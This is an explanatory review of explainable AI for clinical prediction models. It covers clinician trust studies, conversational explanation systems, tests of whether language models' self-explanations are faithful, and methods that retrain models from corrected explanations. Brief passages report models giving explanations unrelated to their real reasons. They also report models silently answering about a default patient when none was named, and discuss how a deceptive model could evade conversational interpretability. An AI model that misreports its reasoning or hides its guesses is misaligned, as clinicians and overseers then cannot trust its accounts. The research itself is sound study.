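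In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), five psychologists from a nine-person screening team at a Danish online clinic tried a working interface on invented patients. The model predicted which of four treatments each patient should get. The interface showed how much the prediction varied when the model ran 100 times with small random changes, and listed the reasons for a treatment beside the reasons against it. The psychologists found both displays helpful because they were used to weighing evidence in similar ways. They were willing to rely on the tool only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview.

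### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 Australian intensive care clinicians, seven doctors and seven nurses, what they thought of this. The online interviews, held between February and July 2024, lasted 45 to 60 minutes and focused on a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early warning system.

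Each clinician looked at two patients. For each patient, the screen listed the three main factors behind the alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method put the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, while the other left it out. For the other patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently. The model's predictions were correct for both patients.

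The disagreement did not greatly worry the clinicians, provided that the alert itself was accurate. Twelve saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, and weighed it with everything else they knew. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. Three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision, and three warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One senior doctor made both points, saying that there were many cases in which different evidence had led to the same conclusion, but that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain". Rahman and colleagues concluded that clinicians tolerate some disagreement when the prediction is right and the explanations make clinical sense, and that disagreement can prompt them to examine the output more critically.

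This attitude to an alert is reasonable, because the next step is to go and look at the patient whichever factor comes first. It would be less reasonable if one explanation pointed to an infection and the other to bleeding, which need different treatment. It also depends on the alert being accurate, which nobody on a ward can check when the alert arrives. Both predictions in the study were correct, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for a false alarm, when those reasons might be their best clue that the alert is wrong.

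Twelve of the clinicians said that they trusted the tool more when it matched their own thinking, but an explanation can match a doctor's thinking without being faithful to the model. In the pneumonia case, the faithful explanation was that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This explanation was valuable because doctors would have found it absurd, which exposed the fault. A method that gave a more sensible reason would have been more convincing and would have hidden the problem.

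Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. The heart patient's ST depression had a SHAP score of 20 points, but editing it lowered the prediction by 30, because the two methods measure different things. An interface that shows both results should label what each one measures. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing and still disagree, at least one is unfaithful, and the developers should find out which before hospitals use the tool.

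### Completeness and time at the bedside

Clinicians have little time to read a complete explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, show how awkward it is to compromise between completeness and brevity. They interviewed 15 German professionals who deal with heart failure: 12 cardiologists, two nurses and an internist. A prototype model used seven blood values to estimate a patient's risk of decompensation, a worsening of heart failure that can require hospital treatment. In interviews of 27 to 43 minutes, everyone saw three static explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals, and a rule from Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient for a prediction. The rule used only two of the blood values and placed the risk anywhere from 67% to 100%.

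Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. Ten thought the rule was too simple to add much ("I already knew that," said the internist), while seven said the counterfactual table took too long to read. The table was also easier to misunderstand. Six at first thought its three rows were measurements of one patient over time. Because one row showed the risk falling as haemoglobin rose, a cardiologist worried that somebody might give a transfusion, which would have been the wrong treatment.

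Eight participants wanted a combination, and one suggested showing the bar chart by default and letting the doctor click through to the counterfactuals. Chromik and Butz recommend the same arrangement, which they call "progressive disclosure". In the Australian study, seven clinicians asked for simple, concise and optional explanations. The clinicians often saw no need for explanations of routine decisions such as allocating beds.

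Layers solve most of the problem, but a busy doctor may never open the second one, so the first must not mislead her. Suppose the heart model's first screen has room for only the two largest scores, 20 points for ST depression and 9 for heart rate. Added to the average of 46%, they come to 75%, but the model predicted 70%. The screen leaves out chest pain type, the only score that lowers the prediction, at −5. A third bar labelled "everything else: −5" would correct the sum and take only a second to read. In a model with dozens of inputs, that bar might be larger than the named ones, which would be a good reason to open the second layer.

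Chromik and Butz describe another solution, a tool for reading chest X-rays. Doctors in a hurry can switch on its "urgent" mode to see only high-confidence explanations. This saves time, but it risks removing the warning signs from the cases that need the most care. If the system has no reliable explanation for a case, the urgent screen should at least show this.

### Fluency and faithfulness

Chromik and Butz advise designers to consider adding a plain-language rationale to a chart, because non-experts may not understand even an accurate chart. The rationale should sound like a person explaining the same case. But it can sound that way and still be unrelated to how the model works.

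The heart patient's 70% prediction could be explained as "His risk is high because his heart muscle runs short of blood during exercise" or as "His ST depression of 2.5 millimetres added 20 percentage points to the prediction." The first explanation is more natural, and a cardiologist might well agree with it. But the model received a number for ST depression and no information about its cause. A program that wrote sentences from medical knowledge alone could still give the first explanation if the engineers replaced the model with one that ignored ST depression. This suggests testing an explanation method by changing what the model relies on and checking whether the explanation changes too.

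Asking users whether they feel they understand will not reveal the fault. Chromik and Butz cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which even empty ("placebic") explanations could give people a sense of understanding.

A language model can answer far more questions than a fixed template, but it may give a reason that nothing in the calculation supports. A template avoids this danger by inserting computed numbers into a prepared sentence, but the result is stiff, and it can answer only the questions its designers foresaw. The sensible compromise is to let the language model interpret the question and word the reply, while a separate explanation method supplies the reasons and figures. A program then checks the reply against those reasons and figures before the user sees it.

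Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour and illustrated it with an invented conversation about lung cancer predictions for 15 women. The user is surprised that living in a city matters so much. The system changes that input, reruns the model, and reports that the prediction can flip for four of the 15. The reply is conversational but based on the model's output. When the system cannot run such a calculation, a stiff or incomplete answer is better than a fluent one that might be false.

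### How far systems have met the requirements

Chromik and Butz searched the literature in December 2020 and reviewed 91 publications, none of which applied all four of their principles in one interface. They thought this understandable, since researchers who want a clean experiment limit how much they vary at once.

*Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed systems that explain through dialogue. A search in February 2023 returned 1,339 records, of which 15 met the review's criteria. Nearly every paper had its own use case, and most were toy problems. One system explained predictions about who survived the *Titanic*, and another used a standard set of German credit records. This makes it hard to compare the systems or to know how they would perform in a bank or hospital.

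Twelve of the 15 systems answered "why" questions. Only four answered "why not", four explained how the model worked overall, and one covered its performance. By the reviewers' count, none answered questions about how to get a different prediction or what changes would leave the prediction the same. These counts slightly understate coverage, because some systems used counterfactuals to answer "why" questions. Still, a person refused a loan would often have had to ask why it was refused to find out how to get it approved.

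Few systems adapted to the individual. Some distinguished between broad groups of users, and a hotel recommender first asked people which aspects of a hotel they cared about. Three systems used the earlier conversation to interpret each question, while another three treated questions mostly separately. None could detect a false assumption in a question. If the heart patient's doctor misread the chart and asked why his high heart rate raised the risk, such a system might explain the effect of heart rate without mentioning that his was low, and so confirm her mistake.

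The systems also had no way to check whether the user had understood an explanation, and their designers rarely stated a goal for the dialogue, so conversations often ended when the user stopped asking questions. Most evaluations relied on questionnaires or exploratory observation. The only one with an objective task, a game in which people and a robot made decisions together, found no significant improvement in performance.

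Most of the 15 systems put computed results into text templates, and none generated free text. The review's search ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so it describes technology that language models have since begun to replace. A current language model can follow a long conversation and adjust its wording for a nurse or a cardiologist without much special engineering. It can also question a false assumption if it has the patient's record to check against. But to explain why a separate risk model predicted 70%, it still needs information from that model or from an explanation method that queries it.

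## How do people question a model about its predictions?

Suppose the heart patient's doctor wants to know, "Why is this patient high risk, and what would change it?" Depending on the system, she looks for the answer on a screen of charts, picks the question from a menu, or types it in her own words. The risk model stays fixed in all three cases, and all three interfaces may use the same explanation methods. The main difference is who decides which method to run. The doctor decides when she uses charts, the designers decide when they build the menu, and a language model decides when she types her question.

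### Dashboards and what-if tools

An explanation dashboard gathers several explanation methods on one point-and-click screen. Examples include the What-If Tool, the Language Interpretability Tool for models that process text, and the open-source Explainer Dashboard. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) used the Explainer Dashboard with a model trained on the Cleveland heart data. This dashboard shows which inputs matter most overall, explains individual predictions, and has sliders for what-if analysis.

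To answer the first half of her question, the doctor opens the page for individual predictions, enters the patient's number and reads his SHAP chart. For the second half, she can move the sliders until the prediction drops below 50%, but she has to search for the right changes herself. The Cleveland data has 13 inputs, so there are 78 possible pairs to try, and she also has to choose values for each pair.

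A dashboard suits users who want to look around, because it shows results they might not have thought to ask for. But they have to know which chart answers their question, and that can be hard. In Barbu and colleagues' small user test, all five participants answered a question about one patient by naming the input that mattered most across all patients.

### Menus and the rules of a conversation

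A menu-driven chatbot does more of this work for the user. Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, designed one that could serve, for example, clinicians who use a system to detect fractures in X-rays. The chatbot asks how much the user knows about AI and about medicine, then offers questions that experts prepared for that kind of user. Each question leads to a suitable explanation method. Users can also type their own question, but if no method fits, the chatbot can only record the question for the designers.

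The chatbot also needs rules for what can happen after it answers. In *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Madumal, Miller and colleagues derived such rules from 398 explanation dialogues, drawn from sources including journalists' interviews, Reddit question-and-answer sessions, US Supreme Court transcripts and conversations with chatbots. They labelled the parts of each dialogue, such as "why" questions, explanations and counter-arguments, and studied their order.

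In the resulting dialogue model, a question leads to an explanation, which the questioner can accept, ask a follow-up question about, or challenge. A challenge can come at any time after an explanation, and a dialogue can also open with an argument. The other side may agree or argue back, after which the conversation ends or returns to explanation. When the doctor objects that a beta-blocker slowed her patient's heart, a system that follows these rules treats her remark as a challenge rather than just repeating the score for heart rate.

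An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes an examination stage, which tests whether the questioner has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, where people just indicated that they had understood. That may be how people talk, but Walton's version seems better for a medical tool, because a doctor who has misread a chart can also say "I see". The transcripts are also a limited guide. Some of the questioners were lawyers and journalists, who question people for a living. The chatbots were ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, and entrants in a 2016 contest for human-like conversation. People rarely argued with these chatbots or gave them background to a question, which may not be true of today's systems.

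Programmers often write the rules of a conversation as a state machine, which lists every permitted move from every point. Wijekoon and colleagues instead used a behaviour tree, a structure developed largely for game characters and robots. Its branches hold the stages of the conversation: greeting the user, learning about them, establishing the question, explaining, handling disagreement, and collecting feedback. A "sequence" node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a "priority" node runs them until one succeeds.

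If the doctor disputes an explanation, the explanation branch counts as failed and the conversation moves to the disagreement branch. There the chatbot asks for details, offers a clarification, and lets her ask a new question. The designers can replace the explanation branch for a different group of users without rewriting the rest, but this design needs more computation because many branches have to stay ready to respond. The chatbot also only records her disagreement and does not change the fracture or risk model.

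Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024), in *Tell me more*, distinguish follow-up questions that seek to complement an explanation, replace it or validate it. A rejected loan applicant who has seen a feature attribution might ask for a description in words, a comparison with similar applications, or the scores from a second algorithm. In their test with 54 people, participants could only ask questions that complemented an explanation. A second algorithm provides weak validation, since the two may agree only because they share a flaw. If the explanation proposes a change, entering that change into the model is a better check.

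### Following a typed question through TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that lets people ask questions about any classifier that works on tables of data. The team tested it on diabetes, credit and reoffending data. One test question, about the reasons for the prediction for patient 100 and what could change it, was almost the same as the doctor's. If engineers connected TalkToModel to the heart model, the doctor could ask it about patient 42.

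A language model first translates the question into a small program, a step called parsing. In the paper's notation, the program would look roughly like this:

`explain(filter(test_data, id, 42, =), feature_importance)`

`cfe(filter(test_data, id, 42, =), 10, no disease)`

In both lines, `filter` selects the patient's record. The first line returns a feature attribution, and the second returns ten counterfactual explanations that lead to "no disease". Other operations change an input, count patients, measure accuracy or look for patterns in the model's mistakes. By the developers' own count, the operations cover 30 of 31 core questions from Liao's question bank.

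A formal grammar defines which programs are valid, and TalkToModel adapts it to each dataset by adding the names of the inputs. For numeric inputs, the grammar accepts only numbers that appear in the user's message, so the program can't contain invented ones. As the language model writes the program, the software blocks every word that the grammar does not allow at that point. The resulting program is always valid, but it may be the wrong one. For example, if the language model leaves out the second line, the doctor gets an accurate answer to only half of her question.

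To teach the language model this translation, the developers wrote 687 templates, such as "Explain the predictions on data with [input] greater than [value]", each with a matching program. Software fills in the blanks from the dataset, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 training examples. The largest model they trained, a version of Google's T5 that is small by today's standards, produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, 66.4% of those on reoffending and 63.5% of those on credit. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from the training examples, the figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%.

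If the doctor then asks "What if he were 20 years older?", the program includes an operation that searches the conversation for the most recent filter and finds patient 42.

Next, TalkToModel runs the program. For the attribution, it computes scores with SHAP and with four settings of LIME, and then tests which of the five sets is most faithful. The test adds small random changes to the inputs that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

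$$\text{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|$$

$$\text{Faith}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Fudge}(f,x,m_k)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the prediction for the patient, ε<sub>*n*</sub> is a set of random changes, and *m* marks the inputs that receive them. The software makes 10,000 random changes to the top-ranked input and averages the results. It repeats this for the top two inputs, and so on up to half of all the inputs, then adds up the averages.

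As a small example, two methods can be compared on only their top two inputs. One method ranks ST depression first and heart rate second. Changing ST depression slightly moves the prediction by 4 percentage points on average, and changing both inputs moves it by 5, so the method scores 9. The other method ranks chest pain type first and ST depression second. Changing chest pain type moves the prediction by 1 point and changing both inputs moves it by 4, so this method scores 5. TalkToModel uses the first method, which scores higher. If two methods score almost the same, it uses the one whose ranking is more stable when the inputs change slightly.

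In a separate test on the diabetes data, the inputs that the selected explanations ranked in the top half moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, compared with 0.083 for SHAP alone and at most 0.072 for LIME. Some of that advantage comes from the test's similarity to the selection method. Selection also depends mainly on the ranking of the inputs. A method that ranked heart rate correctly would get the same faithfulness score even if it reported that heart rate lowered the risk when it actually raised it.

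For the second half of the question, TalkToModel runs DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals. One might lower the ST depression to 1.1 millimetres, while another might change it less and raise the maximum heart rate. The software then inserts the results into prepared sentences to form a reply, usually within two seconds. The language model writes none of the reply, so it can't embellish the results.

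### Letting a language model call functions

Modern language models can do the translation without special training. In function calling, engineers give the language model descriptions of the programs it may use, and the model picks one and fills in the details, such as a patient's number. Barbu and colleagues built the Explainability Assistant this way. In its heart disease version, the language model can choose among 20 functions, including SHAP, DiCE and what-if analysis.

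When the doctor sends her question, the system passes it to the language model with the function descriptions and part of the earlier conversation. The language model returns a list of function calls and a sentence or two about what it will do. For the first half of her question, the call is `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`, and for the second half, it is a call to the counterfactual function. The system's server runs both and displays the results in fixed templates, without passing them to the language model.

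This design protects privacy because the patient's record, SHAP scores and counterfactuals don't reach the outside company that runs the language model. The company does receive what the doctor types, so she could still reveal the patient's name or medication. The design also protects accuracy. The language model can't turn 20 percentage points into 30, and the doctor can check the list of calls to see how the system understood her question.

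This limits the conversation. If the doctor asks why the second factor on the list matters so much, the language model can't identify which factor that is. It also can't summarise a table, point out a surprising result, or detect from the results that it has looked up the wrong patient. One participant in the user test said the assistant tended to return a ranked table when asked for the single most important factor.

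The language model can't learn from the results of a mistaken call, so it has to choose correctly the first time. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 conversational turns. They wrote a few examples by hand, used Claude Opus 4.7 to produce more, screened these with GPT-5.5, and reviewed and corrected them by hand. In 97 of the turns, the right response was to call no function, for instance because the request didn't say which patient it was about. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

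| Model | All 343 turns | No function needed (97) | Request conflicts with earlier conversation (15) | Details carried over from earlier turns (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 Mixture of Experts | 89.8% | 91.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 4 dense | 89.5% | 75.3% | 20.0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 67.0% | 13.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 71.1% | 53.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
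| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 69.1% | 40.0% | 63.2% |

The two Gemma models have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. The Mixture of Experts version responds to ambiguous requests with a clarifying question, sometimes even when the earlier conversation already contains the answer. The dense version usually acts on the most plausible meaning. The Mixture of Experts version is the better choice for a hospital, because an unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, while a wrong guess can produce an explanation of the prediction for a different patient. When a request named no patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes used patient 0 or 1 without indicating this in the response.

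Barbu and colleagues nevertheless used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in their user test, because its connection was more stable and it was easier to integrate. Most of the six models are cheaper, faster ones, so the strongest current models would probably score higher. The best performer has freely available weights, so a hospital could run it on its own computers and process the results without sending them to another company, although the model might still misreport them.

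### Where the errors enter

A system can give a wrong answer because it misreads the question, uses an unfaithful explanation method or embellishes the results when summarizing them. The table compares the designs, including one in which a language model reads the results and writes the reply.

| Design | Misread question | Unfaithful method | Embellished summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | The user opens the wrong chart | Possible | No written summary |
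| Menu-driven chatbot | The user picks a question that doesn't quite fit | Possible | Unlikely with prepared text |
| TalkToModel | The parser writes the wrong program | Less likely, because it compares five sets of scores | Templates prevent it |
| Explainability Assistant | The language model picks the wrong function or patient | Possible, because it relies on SHAP alone for attribution | Templates protect the results, but not the text beside them |
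| Language model that writes the reply | The language model picks the wrong function or patient | Possible | Possible unless a program checks the reply |

Users can catch a misread question most easily when the reply repeats what the system looked up, provided they read that part. TalkToModel's replies name the group of patients they describe, and the Explainability Assistant lists its function calls.

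Fixed templates don't correct an unfaithful explanation method, because they display a misleading score as accurately as a good one. What-if analysis avoids the problem by running the model itself. Designers can sometimes avoid it too. The heart model behind the Explainability Assistant is a decision tree with at most four questions for any patient, so printing those questions and their answers would explain the prediction exactly, without SHAP.

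Embellishment is the hardest error for a user to notice. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a traveller who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination. The chatbot replies that it chose somewhere with family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did mention both, but he can't tell whether they affected the recommendation or whether the chatbot came up with the reason afterwards.

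### When the language model is what needs explaining

The traveller's case is harder than the doctor's because the chatbot both made the recommendation and explained it, so there was no separate model for a function to query. The same problem arises when a doctor asks a general language model for a diagnosis and then for its reasons.

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood, and adapts its explanations to fit. The person in turn becomes better at predicting the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internal parts.

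One of their examples is a chess program that has discovered an unfamiliar strategy. A conversational version could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, set suitable puzzles and answer questions about them. Researchers could then test whether the player recognises the strategy in new positions. Similarly, they could test whether a doctor who has talked to the diagnostic model can predict its output for the next patient.

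Kim and colleagues accept that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one, so they prefer inspective methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches in "open-model surgery", where researchers alter parts of the network while asking the model to explain what has changed. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see inside it, but they would catch a lie only if they could interpret what they saw.

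Interactive explanations are also hard to evaluate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the explanation depends on the path of the conversation, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with others. Kim and colleagues propose using language models in place of people in early tests, and asking the model for a written report at the end that others can check.

A more basic objection is that even a cooperative model may be unable to answer correctly. Kim and colleagues concede that models "do not know why they behave as they do" and compare them to native speakers who can't state the rules of their own grammar. They hope the person and the model can work out the reasons together by trying new cases. Much of the evidence would then come from how the model behaves on those cases, which the conversation helps to choose.

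### Are models' accounts of themselves faithful?

Researchers can't observe a language model's reasons directly, so they have to test its explanations indirectly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if a model changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should have mentioned age.

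They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

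$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, accuracy has risen by 6 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 30%. The tested models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations helped on average. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2's answer was that a car should drive on into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was that the car should swerve.

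An explanation might help because it is sensible, whether or not it reflects the model's own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 30–36% to 28–33%. A model's own explanations seem to contain some information about it that another model's explanations lack, but most of the benefit remained after the swap. The observers were also AI models, so the study doesn't show how much the explanations would help a doctor.

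The second half of the doctor's question, what would change the prediction, is easier to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on classifying film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each model had to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its own answer, then classify the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but also less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and newer ones may do better.

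A model's reports about its own state seem unreliable too. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that changing the wording around a task could change what a model reported, such as its uncertainty, even when the underlying state stayed the same. There is also no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because different tests rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that many tests don't account for the fact that a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

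A doctor who uses a language model for diagnosis should therefore treat its explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the explanation is that the patient's age made no difference, she can submit the same record with a different age. If it is that a lower ST depression would have changed the diagnosis, she can enter the lower value. She should run both versions several times, each in a new conversation, so that the model's earlier answers don't influence later ones.

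## How can people correct a model through its explanations?

Editing an input or questioning a chatbot doesn't change the risk model. For the doctor's objection about the beta-blocker to change it, the system has to turn that objection into something a training program can use. Explanatory interactive learning does this by training the model on a person's corrections to its explanations as well as its answers. The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* lists 22 methods that use people's feedback on explanations. Ten add a term to the objective that training minimises, six change the training data, and six adjust the model or its output in other ways.

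### Editing the weights

The most direct way is to let people change the model's weights. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built EluciDebug to do this. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction, with the most influential in the largest type. A separate chart shows every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each folder. The user can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down.

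The classifier multiplies together the probabilities of a message's words in each folder. For word *w* and folder *c*, the probability is:

$$\Pr(w\mid c)=\frac{p_{wc}+F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

*F* is the number of times the word appears in messages already in the folder. *p* is the number of imaginary appearances added to that count, normally 1, so that a word absent from the folder doesn't get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar changes *p*. The sums run over all the words the classifier uses.

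Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear a total of 40 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in the Stanley Cup, appears three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder. With an imaginary count of 1 added for each word, the probabilities of "Stanley" are 4/50 for hockey and 1/50 for baseball, so each mention multiplies the odds of hockey by four. If the user raises the word's imaginary count for hockey from 1 to 5, its hockey probability becomes 8/54 and each mention multiplies the odds by 7.4. As she files more messages, the real counts grow and would gradually outweigh her change, so EluciDebug raises the imaginary count along with them.

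Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Participants started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used the full version, and a control group of 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only file messages. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both misfiled and missed messages. The EluciDebug group's classifiers averaged 0.85 and the control group's 0.77, although the EluciDebug group filed 47 messages each and the control group filed 182 each.

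The control group was at a disadvantage because its classifier could use only ten words at a time, while EluciDebug users ended up with about 36. When the researchers retrained everyone's classifier on all the words in the filed messages, the control group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. But it had needed about four times as many filed messages to reach that score, and it was never ahead when the groups were compared after the same number of actions. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce or slow to produce, and people may do better to label more examples when each takes only a second.

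EluciDebug users also scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the classifier worked, compared with 10.4 for the control group. They had an advantage, because only they had a chart of the important words beside the questions. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic, where such a chart would help most. Both groups averaged less than 2 points out of 8 on the effect of folder size, which EluciDebug also explained.

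### Teaching with counterexamples

EluciDebug depends on weights that people can read, and a neural network has no single weight for "Stanley". CAIPI, which Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced, works with any classifier because it changes the training data instead:

1. The program trains a model on a small set of labelled cases.
2. It picks an unlabelled case, usually one about which the model is uncertain.
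3. The model predicts the label, and LIME identifies the inputs that mattered most.
4. A person checks both. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the reasons are wrong, she marks the inputs that should not have counted.
5. For each marked input, the program makes several copies of the case with a different value for that input and the same label. These are the counterexamples.
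6. The program adds the case and its copies to the training data, retrains the model, and returns to step 2 until the model is good enough or the person's time runs out.

Suppose a scan confirms the model's prediction that the heart patient has the disease, but the doctor marks his heart rate as irrelevant. CAIPI copies his record with different heart rates, such as 95, 140 and 170, and labels every copy "disease". A model that relies heavily on heart rate fits some of these copies badly, so retraining makes it rely on heart rate less.

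She objected to the heart rate only because of the beta-blocker, but enough corrections like this would teach the model to ignore heart rate in everyone. None of the 13 inputs in the Cleveland data records medication, so the model cannot learn the exception no matter how many cases she marks. The engineers would first have to add beta-blocker use to the data.

Teso and Kersting found a related limit with small coloured images. An image counted as positive if its four corners were the same colour, or if the three pixels in the middle of the top row were all different. In every image either both rules held or neither did, so labels alone could not show which rule the user had in mind. Corrections to the explanations supplied that information and steered one type of classifier towards the intended rule, but they had little effect on another type, which was poorly suited to rules that use only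 a few pixels.

Their most striking result comes from a set of 70,000 clothing pictures, each with a small grey patch added in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a neural network was right on 98% of the training pictures but only 48% of the test pictures. One counterexample for each training picture raised the test figure to 82%, and five raised it to 86%.

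A program, not a person, supplied these corrections. It knew where the patches were, and every correction was assumed to be right and complete. The experiment therefore shows that good corrections can repair a model, but not that people would notice the fault or mark it accurately. It also leaves out the labour of marking the 60,000 training pictures by hand, which would take 100 hours at six seconds a picture. One instruction to ignore the corners would have been enough, but CAIPI collects its corrections case by case.

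### CAIPI on medical scans

In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) tried the method on CT scans with no planted patches. The model had to tell chest scans from abdomen scans. It started with 100 labelled scans and received another 100 one at a time. In their interface, the user outlines the part of the scan that should have mattered, and the program makes copies that contain only this part, resized, rotated and moved. The researchers also tried asking for a corrected explanation when the prediction was wrong, which the original CAIPI does not do. The table gives the best accuracy each version reached.

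| Copies per correction | Explanations corrected only when the prediction is right | Explanations also corrected when the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| 1 | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 94.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 97.5% |

With zero copies, the corrections to explanations have no effect, so both columns describe the same procedure. Their results still differ by 0.8 percentage points, which must be chance, and no gain from adding copies is larger than that. The explanations did not clearly improve either. The overlap between the region LIME highlighted and the region the researchers had marked as correct stayed between about 40% and 45%.

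Standard training on 14,000 scans reached 94.7%, so 200 well-chosen scans were enough for this task. Fewer scans were needed because of how they were chosen, not because of the corrections, since the row without corrections shows the same reduction. Slany and colleagues suggest that labelling alone worked so well that it left little to improve. Corrected explanations can help only if the model has learned a wrong reason, and there are few wrong reasons to learn when telling a chest from an abdomen. A hospital would do better to look for signs of a wrong reason, such as a fall in accuracy on another hospital's scans, before asking radiologists to outline anything.

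### Penalising the wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the correction into the training objective. A person marks inputs that should not matter, and training then penalises the model for being sensitive to them:

$$L=-\sum_n\sum_k y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2$$

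The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *y*<sub>*nk*</sub> is 1 if case *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*<sub>*nk*</sub> is the predicted probability. The second part is the penalty for wrong reasons. *A*<sub>*nd*</sub> is 1 if the person marked input *d* of case *n* as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how far a small change in that input would move the prediction. The coefficient λ sets how much this penalty counts. The full version also has a term, common in machine learning, that keeps the weights small.

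For example, a logistic model with no bias term might detect pneumonia from two inputs, a shadow on the lung (weight 1) and a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays (weight 2). On an X-ray with both, each input is 1, so the weighted sum is 3 and the predicted probability *p* is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−3</sup>), or about 0.95. A radiologist labels the hospital marker as irrelevant. With two classes, the derivative is the input's weight times (1 − 2*p*). For the marker, that is 2 × (1 − 1.905), or −1.81, and its square is about 3.28. This square, multiplied by λ, is the penalty for relying on the marker.

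A model with a weight of 3 on the shadow and 0 on the marker would give the same probability of 0.95 and have a penalty of zero. If the shadow and the marker always appear together in the training data, the first part of the objective is equal for both models, and only the penalty favors the corrected one. For an X-ray with the shadow from another hospital, which prints no marker, the original model predicts a probability of 0.73, while the corrected model still predicts 0.95.

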